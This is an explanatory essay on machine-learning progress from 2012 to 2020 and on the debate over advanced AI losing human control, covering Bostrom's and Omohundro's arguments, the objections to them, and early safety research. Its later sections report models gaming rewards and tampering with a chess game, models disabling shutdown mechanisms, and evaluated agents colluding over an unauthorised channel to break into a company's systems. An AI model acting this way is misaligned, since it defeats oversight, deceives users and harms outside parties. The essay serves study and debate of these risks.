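# Public and expert concerns about advanced AI in the late 2010s, and how benefits were weighed against risks

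## What machine learning achieved between 2012 and 2020

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, choosing a move in a game or translating a sentence. Between about 2014 and 2020, one branch of the field improved quickly, and a fairly short list of technical results led researchers, public figures, journalists and governments to begin arguing about what much more capable systems would do to society. They worried about biased decisions, lost jobs, new weapons, deliberate misuse, and machines that people could no longer correct or stop. Most also expected large benefits, and they often described both the benefits and the risks in the same speech or report.

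In machine learning, a branch of AI, a programmer sets up a model with adjustable numbers and a procedure that adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. A spam filter can be made this way instead of by writing rules by hand, such as one that blocks any message mentioning a lottery. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes machine learning as finding and exploiting statistical correlations in data to raise some measure of performance, and dates the field to a checkers program of the late 1950s. The result depends heavily on the examples and on the measure. If past decisions in the data were unfair, a model that fits them well will repeat the unfairness.

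Every result below came from a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. The first layer takes in the pixels of a photograph, for example, and the last gives a score for each possible label. During training, software compares the scores with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After enough corrections, the network can label photographs it was not trained on. No one specifies which features the network should use, and it is hard to work out from the weights which ones it does use. "Deep learning" means using networks with many layers. The idea was decades old by 2012, and Dean and colleagues attributed its late success to more data and more computation.

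All the systems of this period were narrow AI, meaning that each handled the kind of task its training covered. A general AI, which would handle most of the intellectual tasks a person can, including unfamiliar ones, did not exist. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) contrasts chess programs, which had beaten world champions since 1997 but were good for nothing else, with a superintelligence, which would outdo people in pursuing virtually every goal. "Advanced AI" was used loosely at the time and could mean anything from a better narrow system to a superintelligence. Much of the argument was about how far progress in narrow systems was evidence about general ones.

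### Images, games and language

The first result came from an annual contest, begun in 2010, in which research teams competed to label photographs from ImageNet, a huge collection of hand-labelled images. The contest used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels per picture, and it scored an error only if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, gives winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network with 60 million weights, now usually called AlexNet, and got 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. (The 15.3% also quoted for AlexNet is for a version trained on extra images.) A year later the vast majority of entries used deep networks.

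The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares the 2015 figure with an error of about 5% for a trained person, and notes that people sometimes called the result "super-human". The human figure rests on little evidence. One annotator practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong; a second practised on only 100 and got 12.0% wrong. Over a third of the first annotator's mistakes were confusions between near-identical categories, mostly animals, in a test with more than 120 breeds of dog. About a fifth of the errors made by GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and others involved photo filters, paintings or plush toys. The first annotator made no mistakes over small objects or artistic depictions. The networks did beat a trained person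 in 2015, but the test rewarded knowing dog breeds, and they could only pick labels from a fixed list.

A photograph in a contest comes with a right answer. A move in a game usually doesn't, because a good one may pay off only thousands of frames later. Reinforcement learning is the kind of machine learning for that situation: software acts, receives a reward now and then, and adjusts itself to collect more. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to seven old Atari video games. They worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the next year. Their network took in the last four screen images and gave, for each joystick action $a$ in situation $s$, an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to come. Training pushed those estimates towards agreement with the equation

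$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next.

The program was new in that it learned from the pixels and the score, without being told what a ball or a paddle was. The same design and settings were used for all seven games, except for a small change to make the lasers in Space Invaders visible, though the program had to be trained from scratch on each game. It averaged 168 points at Breakout against an expert's 31, and it also beat the expert at Pong and Enduro. At Seaquest it scored 1,705 against the expert's 28,010, and Mnih and colleagues attributed such failures to the need for a strategy that extends over a long time. A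 larger version, described in Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and passed 75% of a professional's level on more than half of them. Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, remained among the hardest. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got better results on it by starting the program from places that human players had already reached. Success across a standard set of 57 Atari games came only in 2020, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

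Progress at the board game Go drew more attention outside the field than Atari scores had. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, and programs that worked mainly by searching ahead had not mastered it. DeepMind's AlphaGo used networks, trained first on human experts' games and then on games against itself, to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning, so its search could ignore most of the possibilities. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, and won 4–1. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), called it a milestone reached a decade early.

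Press coverage of AlphaGo made large claims. Fortune (2016) said that Go demands creativity and intuition, and that computers had won at chess or Jeopardy by calculating all possible moves or by rote. This is wrong about chess, because no computer can calculate every line of play, and chess programs also relied on rules for judging positions. An agency report, *Google computer wins final game against S. Korean Go master* (2016), repeated DeepMind's description of a program capable of "intuitive" thought with wide uses in the real world. IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* noted that the same methods could in principle be applied to other domains, including the reader's job.

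Lee had won the fourth game. According to *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (Physics Today, 2016), he avoided major mistakes and took advantage of AlphaGo's poor moves. After the match, he maintained that people could still challenge the program (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*), but within about a year they no longer could. However, AlphaGo could only play Go, and a team member had to place its stones on the board.

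AlphaGo had started from a library of human games, whereas AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, started from the rules alone and learned by playing against itself millions of times. The same method worked for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind published a fuller account in 2018, in which AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero needed exact rules, a board in full view, an unambiguous winner and the freedom to lose millions of games without causing harm, none of which is available in hospitals or on roads.

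Language systems could also practise on ordinary text, which nobody had to label. BERT, a network that Google researchers released in October 2018, learned by filling in words hidden in passages from books and Wikipedia. Engineers could then adapt it to a particular job with a modest number of labelled examples, and it set records on eleven language tests. It was no use for writing prose, and some of its high scores were less impressive than they looked. In 2019 the linguists McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen examined a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that it relied heavily on whether the two sentences shared words, and that it did very badly on pairs designed so that this shortcut gave the wrong answer.

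OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could produce several paragraphs of passable English. It could also attempt translation and summary without having been trained for either, but it did them badly. Its text wandered, repeated itself, and sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI at first held back the largest version because it feared misuse. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with more than a hundred times as many weights, and it could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its input. Both models still handled only text, but "narrow" was becoming a less suitable description because they could attempt so many different tasks.

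### The growth of computing power

Progress was this fast partly because laboratories kept spending more. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computation (or "compute") used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in capacity every two years, it would have grown sevenfold.

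OpenAI's analysts measured each training run in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a million billion operations a second for a day. If a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by chip speed, training time and an assumed rate of use, usually a third. For AlexNet, the second method multiplies two chips by 0.00158 petaflop/s each, 5.5 days and a rate of use of 0.33, which gives just under 0.006 petaflop/s-days. The direct count gives 0.0054. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's chart and notes, puts the likely error at a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the 300,000-fold increase. The notes also list important results that needed little computation. The Transformer, the 2017 network design that BERT and GPT-2 are based on, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero (AlphaZero's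 immediate predecessor) used.

The weak point of OpenAI's trend was its sample of 15 systems, with AlphaGo Zero at the top end. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used 123 systems and found a doubling time of about six months from 2010 to 2022. It also treated very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, as a separate group whose compute doubled about every ten months. A single line from the small models of 2012 to the very large ones of 2017 rises faster than the trend in either group, which is roughly how Sevilla and colleagues explain OpenAI's figure. They acknowledge that the division into two groups is a judgement call.

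Epoch AI, a research organisation, later extended the data to May 2024 and found that computation for notable models grew 4.1 times a year, again doubling about every six months. Its analysts treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier because most of its computation went into simulating games, and they found that growth among the largest models had slowed around 2018. For the largest models up to June 2020, their data show growth of 6.9 times a year, compared with the ten times a year that OpenAI reported. Over five years, those rates compound to about 16,000 times and 100,000 times. OpenAI therefore overestimated the rate, although growth did far exceed Moore's law.

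OpenAI concluded from its chart that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use at once, and it followed this with a recruitment notice.

### The concerns and the benefits

By 2018, people in quite different professions had raised many concerns about AI. Journalists at ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (2016), about software that scores criminal defendants, which Dean and colleagues say helped prompt research on fairness in machine learning. Lawyers at Georgetown University examined police face recognition in *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016). Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford wrote *The Future of Employment* (2013). The machine-learning researchers Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and many others in AI and robotics signed a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. Brundage, Avin and colleagues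 brought technical and policy people together for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and OpenAI adopted a public charter the same year. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the best-known statement of the fear that people might lose control of AI altogether.

| Concern | An early prominent statement | Benefit usually named beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | ProPublica (2016): risk scores wrongly marked Black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones | Faster and more consistent decisions |
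| Privacy and surveillance | Georgetown lawyers (2016): about half of American adults were in face-recognition databases open to police | Finding suspects and missing people |
| Jobs | Frey and Osborne (2013): computers could take over nearly half of US jobs | Higher productivity and economic growth |
| Accidents | Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016): a badly specified goal can lead a machine to do unintended damage | Safer roads, help in homes and hospitals |
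| Weapons | Open letter (2015): autonomous weapons would start a global arms race | Fewer soldiers at risk |
| Misuse | Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018): AI would make attacks cheaper and open up new kinds | Better defence against the same attacks |
| Concentration of power | OpenAI's charter (2018): AI should not "unduly concentrate power" | Wealth and new abilities for everyone |
| Loss of control | Bostrom (2014): a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be impossible to stop | Cures, discoveries and very fast growth |

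People at the time constantly put the two columns side by side. This is a benefit-risk framing, which presents AI as a set of gains and dangers to be weighed against each other. The framing shapes what an audience thinks is at stake, because whoever sets it up chooses which gains and dangers to include. It also makes it easy to forget that gains and harms may fall on different people. For example, face recognition benefits a police force that uses it to identify a suspect but harms a stranger whom the software mistakes for that suspect.

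Pueyo criticised one such framing while it was current. He observed that most writers on superintelligence considered two cases, a friendly machine and a hostile one, with the best and worst imaginable consequences for humanity. They mostly traced hostility to a mistake in specifying or programming the machine's goals, so they treated the danger as a technical problem and left out the economic system in which firms build AI. Pueyo then imagined that engineers had solved the technical problem and that superintelligent machines served firms competing to grow. He argued that most people could still end up badly off. Pueyo advocated degrowth (a planned reduction of economic activity), and one can doubt his economics, but his example shows how a framing can determine what counts as a solution before anyone weighs the benefits and risks.

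As of late 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Its index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (trained to work through a problem in steps) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A single system now handles conversation, programming and advanced mathematics, which would have been three separate research programmes in 2018.

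## The argument that advanced AI could escape human control

In 2014, loss of control had less evidence behind it than any of the other concerns, as nobody could point to a case of people being unable to correct or stop a powerful AI system. People who took the concern seriously had to argue from how machines work and how people give them goals. Bostrom thought loss of control could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Parts of the argument are much older than deep learning, and the people who contributed them disagreed about how hopeful to be.

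### The steps of the argument

The first step in this argument came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he disputed the common belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it and so must always remain open to correction. He cited a checkers program that scored moves by features such as pieces won and freedom to move, and adjusted the weight of each feature by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

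Wiener's points about time and purpose describe more serious losses of control than losing at checkers. A person can stop a machine only if they know that it is going wrong. Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also gave examples of machines with the wrong purpose. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before he noticed. A machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory left out what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they "really desire".

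The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason to expect machines to become far more capable than people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Scott Alexander quoted the passage about the last invention in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), on the blog Slate Star Codex, but left out the proviso about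 control.

Good's inference has a gap because a better designer also faces a harder design problem, and his definition does not guarantee that skill grows faster than difficulty.

Wiener had remarked that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, but his only explanation of why a capable machine would resist correction was the analogy of a clever slave with a dull master. Stephen Omohundro, a former professor of computer science, proposed a mechanism in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

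Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used a chess-playing robot to illustrate how advanced AI could escape human control. He started from a result in economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. An agent that avoids all such waste behaves as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to each outcome and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro expected that self-modifying machines would move towards this pattern, because removing each inconsistency would help them reach their goals.

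The step to self-protection fits in one line. Let $V$ be the value, by the robot's own measure, of the chess it will play if it keeps running. Let $p$ be the chance that its operators will switch it off, and $c$ the value of the chess it gives up while it blocks the switch. If blocking always works, it is the better plan whenever

$$pV > c$$

A chess-playing robot could have reason to block its own shutdown without fearing death, because it would win fewer games if switched off. The same reasoning favours protecting its goal, since a robot reprogrammed to play checkers would win fewer games of chess, and gathering energy, materials and computers. However, the argument applies only to a machine that can represent its operators and the off switch, can block shutdown, and gives weight to games after shutdown. AlphaZero, whose only options were moves on a board, met none of these conditions.

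In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into two theses. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of calculating digits of pi or making paperclips. He argued that even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would obey, a machine could be superb at planning without being fully rational in that sense. He added that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a machine any goal one likes. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both in theory and as physical machines.

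The instrumental convergence thesis is a more careful version of Omohundro's idea. Some intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most adults file tax returns, but nobody supposes they have a drive to do so. He also listed exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible, or because storing part of them takes too many resources.

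These two theses do not imply a catastrophe without a further claim about power. In an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, John Danaher (2014) identified the missing premise as a first-mover thesis, the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* includes a similar premise and describes the conclusion as a "plausible default outcome", which is weaker than a prediction.

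Bostrom (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, argued that good behaviour during testing might not show that a machine is safe. A machine with the goal of making its sponsor happy would at first give helpful answers and earn money, since it had no better method. Once it was capable enough, it might find that electrodes in the sponsor's brain worked better, and hide this discovery until nobody could stop it. Bostrom called such a change the treacherous turn. If he was right, years of good behaviour by weaker systems would be poor evidence about stronger ones. A weakness of the hypothesis is that observers cannot refute it just by watching a machine behave well.

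Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, traced the problem to the way engineers build AI. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article drawn from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he described a "standard model" in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argued that people cannot specify everything they care about, so a sufficiently capable machine will damage whatever they left out. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence of it.

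Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a group that included Russell, worked out in *The Off-Switch Game* why uncertainty could help. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth an unknown amount $u$ to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person allows the action exactly when $u$ is positive, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0)$$

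The left side is the expected value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the expected value of the better of the other two choices. If $u$ is equally likely to be $+10$ or $-6$, acting at once is worth 2 on average, while deferring is worth 5 because the person blocks the bad case, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain of $u$, and it weakens if the person often makes mistakes.

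Several of these premises are claims about what engineers will build and how it will behave, and no amount of reasoning can establish them.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People will build machines that outperform them at most intellectual work | Empirical, a forecast | A lasting halt well short of that level |
| Machines will act or improve faster than people can check them | Empirical | Slow gains, or methods of checking that keep pace |
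| High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal | Conceptual | A proof that planning skill requires good goals |
| The goals machines acquire will miss things people care about | Empirical | Training that reliably conveys what people want |
| Survival, stable goals and resources help with most final goals | Mostly logical, for an agent that plans far ahead | Many ordinary goals for which they do not help |
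| Real machines will act on such reasoning | Empirical | Capable systems that keep to limits even when breaking them would pay |
| A machine could defeat efforts to stop it | Empirical | Containment that works against very capable systems |

### Objections and replies

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that the argument confuses intelligence with autonomy. He said the dystopian view assumes that a smart computer "will create its own goals, and have its own will" (quoted by Ramez Naam in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that the risk needs no spontaneous malevolence, because the danger comes from a process more intelligent than the people who specified its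 objectives. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a similar point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He wrote that human extinction would be a side effect of a machine's use of resources and would involve no malice.

This reply refutes the idea that a machine must invent its own goals, but it does not answer all of Etzioni's objection. A program that labels photographs has no opportunity to seize resources, however accurate it becomes. The argument applies only to systems that carry out long plans in the world, which were rare in 2015. Whether companies would build them depended partly on commercial factors, and by 2026 the leading laboratories were running them in large numbers.

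Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that machines have no drive to dominate because they never went through natural selection. They wrote that intelligence does not produce such a drive any more than horns do, and gave the example of female Asian elephants, which are clever but do not form clear dominance hierarchies. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same case in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

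LeCun, Zador and Pinker all accepted a claim close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can serve any goal. They found this reassuring because they expected people to choose harmless goals. Their disagreement with Russell was over subgoals. Russell argued that a machine will avoid being switched off whatever its objective, because being switched off would make the objective hard to achieve. Evidence about animals such as elephants therefore has little bearing on the disagreement. A more relevant test would be whether a capable system with a mundane task evades control when doing so would improve its results.

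The evolutionary argument also holds only while nothing selects among AI systems. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think AI capable of evolving could be dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

Pinker also called the paperclip scenario self-refuting, because it assumes that engineers could be brilliant enough to build an almost omnipotent machine yet foolish enough not to test it, and that the machine could transmute elements yet not understand what people meant. In his view, interpreting a speaker's intention and balancing conflicting goals are parts of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) argued similarly in the New York Times that general intelligence requires common sense and social judgement. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted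 that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that the program might understand the trouble perfectly well and still choose the same plan, if its objective gave that trouble no weight.

I think Russell is right about the logic, but Pinker identified a weakness in the stories. They were persuasive largely because the machines in them took instructions literally, and later language models turned out to be good at working out what people mean. Whether training makes a machine act on what it has understood is still an open question.

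Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said the problem was too distant. In an interview from February 2015 or earlier, he told Splinter that he saw no more point in working to prevent evil AI than in "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars" (*The case against killer robots*, reposted by Siegel, 2015). He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, according to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, and again in an account from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Each time, he said jobs were the more serious worry.

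Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody knows how long it would take. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, since companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He considered it closer to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The argument also did not depend on human-level AI arriving soon. Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom both expected it later than AI scientists tended to.

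But Ng had also said in the first interview that evil AI was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. The asteroid analogy does not answer this objection, because astronomers know what an asteroid is and roughly how to deflect one. In 2015 it was fair to ask what practical work a researcher worried about superintelligence should do.

Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, argued that people overestimate progress. When a person correctly labels a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park, we can assume they also know what a frisbee is for and whether one can eat it. Observers wrongly assume the same of a program that labels the photograph correctly. Brooks also mocked the habit of extending exponential curves. The memory of Apple's iPod doubled repeatedly, reaching 160 gigabytes in 2007. If that trend had continued, a 2017 model would have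 had about 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone that year had 256. He also thought that very capable machines would arrive gradually, in a world that had already adapted to their predecessors.

Pinker added Naam's argument against Good's intelligence explosion, which was that a superintelligent program that designed a faster chip would still have to wait for someone to build a factory. In reply to such doubts, Dafoe and Russell cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. But one failed forecast is little evidence of how often sceptics are wrong. Brooks described the systems of 2017 accurately, and having to build factories does slow progress, but the breadth of language models by 2026 makes his distinction between performing a task and having general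 competence much less reassuring than it was.

Another complaint was that people who dwell on danger ignore the benefits. Etzioni cited fewer medical errors and car accidents, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell disagreed, arguing that nobody would build advanced AI without large benefits, and that those benefits would not arrive if its makers failed to manage the risks. He pointed to nuclear power, where the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had sharply reduced what the industry could deliver. On this view, safety work is necessary to get the benefits, so one need not weigh total benefits against total risks. The argument gives little guidance on how much delay would be worth accepting, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

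The two sides were closer than their exchanges suggest. Alexander listed well-known AI researchers who had voiced concern, among them Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that sceptics mostly said human-level AI was nowhere near and banning AI research would be foolish, and that leading worriers agreed on both points.

### How the worry became a research programme

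*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was an answer to Ng's question about productive work. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, left superintelligence aside and wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five problems.

Negative side effects can occur when an AI system's goal covers only part of its environment. A robot rewarded for moving a box, for example, may knock over a vase in its path. Nobody can list every object the robot should avoid damaging, so Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the surroundings, compared with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. However, such a penalty would also apply to changes the task requires, such as moving the box.

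Reward hacking occurs when a machine gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes instead of cleaning. Omohundro had described the same failure in a chess robot that increases its counter of games won instead of playing. He thought designers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of the world instead of the counter, but a real robot learns about the world only through sensors, which can give false readings or be tampered with.

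Scalable oversight concerns goals that take too much time or effort to check often. A person could spend hours inspecting an office after a robot cleans it, but could not do so thousands of times. The robot therefore has to learn from signals that are easy to check, such as whether the floor looks clean, and from occasional thorough inspections. It might need to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones.

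A robot that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous, which is known as the problem of safe exploration. A cleaning robot can experiment with mopping techniques, for example, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Practice in simulation can help, as can limiting experiments to areas where mistakes would do little harm.

The last problem, distributional shift, occurs when conditions differ from those in training. Methods that worked for the robot in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor, particularly if it remains confident in them. The researchers wanted machines to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously, for instance by asking a person.

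Side effects and reward hacking are versions of Wiener's wrong purpose at a scale engineers could study. Later in 2016, OpenAI published a real case in Clark and Amodei's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, which described a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around it. The OpenAI researchers had assumed that the points would be a good enough stand-in for racing.

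The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Circling earned more points than racing on because the boat could hit the same targets many times instead of passing each one once, so training strengthened the circling. The learning method had worked, and the mistake was in the researchers' choice of score. The agent had no concept of a race to win, and its behaviour involved no deception or resistance.

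Researchers at DeepMind then built small tests for several such failures. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains eight video-game-like worlds, each on a grid no larger than ten squares by ten. Each has a visible reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden score that measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted. In one world the agent earns reward for watering tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. In another, the agent may be interrupted at one square on its way to the goal, but it can press a button to disable the interruption. Two leading learning programs of the time failed to solve the set satisfactorily, as might be expected, since they had no access to the hidden score.

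If a written score is the weak point, people might train a machine without writing one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, tried this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched pairs of clips, a second or two long, and picked the one that looked closer to the desired behaviour. A network then learned to predict a reward for each moment, so that the total predicted rewards $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ of two clips matched the person's choices:

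$$P(\text{person prefers } A) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

If clip $A$ scores 2 points more than clip $B$, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person prefers it. A reinforcement-learning program was trained to maximise the predicted reward while the person kept comparing new clips. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define by formula. Laboratories later used the same basic method to train chatbots. The method could also teach a program to satisfy the viewer without doing the task. In one experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

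Experiments in toy settings can show that a failure is possible and exactly how it happens, and they let researchers compare remedies with few resources, but they cannot show how often the failure will happen in a hospital or a power station. The designers of a gridworld put the bucket there themselves, and they could write down the hidden score because the world had so few squares. Nobody can write that score for most real jobs, which was Russell's objection. The agents also had no general knowledge of people, so the experiments could not test whether a machine that understood its situation would resist correction.

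### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Language models with access to computers made that test possible. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) of Palisade Research ran an experiment close to Omohundro's example, asking models to beat a very strong chess program. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that some reasoning models often tampered with the game instead of trying to win by legal moves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found similar conduct in ordinary technical work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% at a broader set. When METR's researchers asked o3 whether such conduct matched what the user intended, it answered no all ten times. This is fairly direct evidence for Russell's reply to Brooks, because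 the model could recognise the user's intention and still act against it.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly told not to, and in some conditions they did so in up to 97% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instruction, which is hard to reconcile with a stable calculation of the $pV > c$ kind. Training that rewards finishing tasks and confusion about which instruction takes priority might explain much of the behavior. Still, LeCun's claim that machines would not protect themselves unless someone built in the instinct looks weaker, because nobody had deliberately built it into these models.

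All of this took place in settings that researchers had arranged, but an incident in July 2026 affected a real company. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being evaluated on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked, more than stealing the answers.

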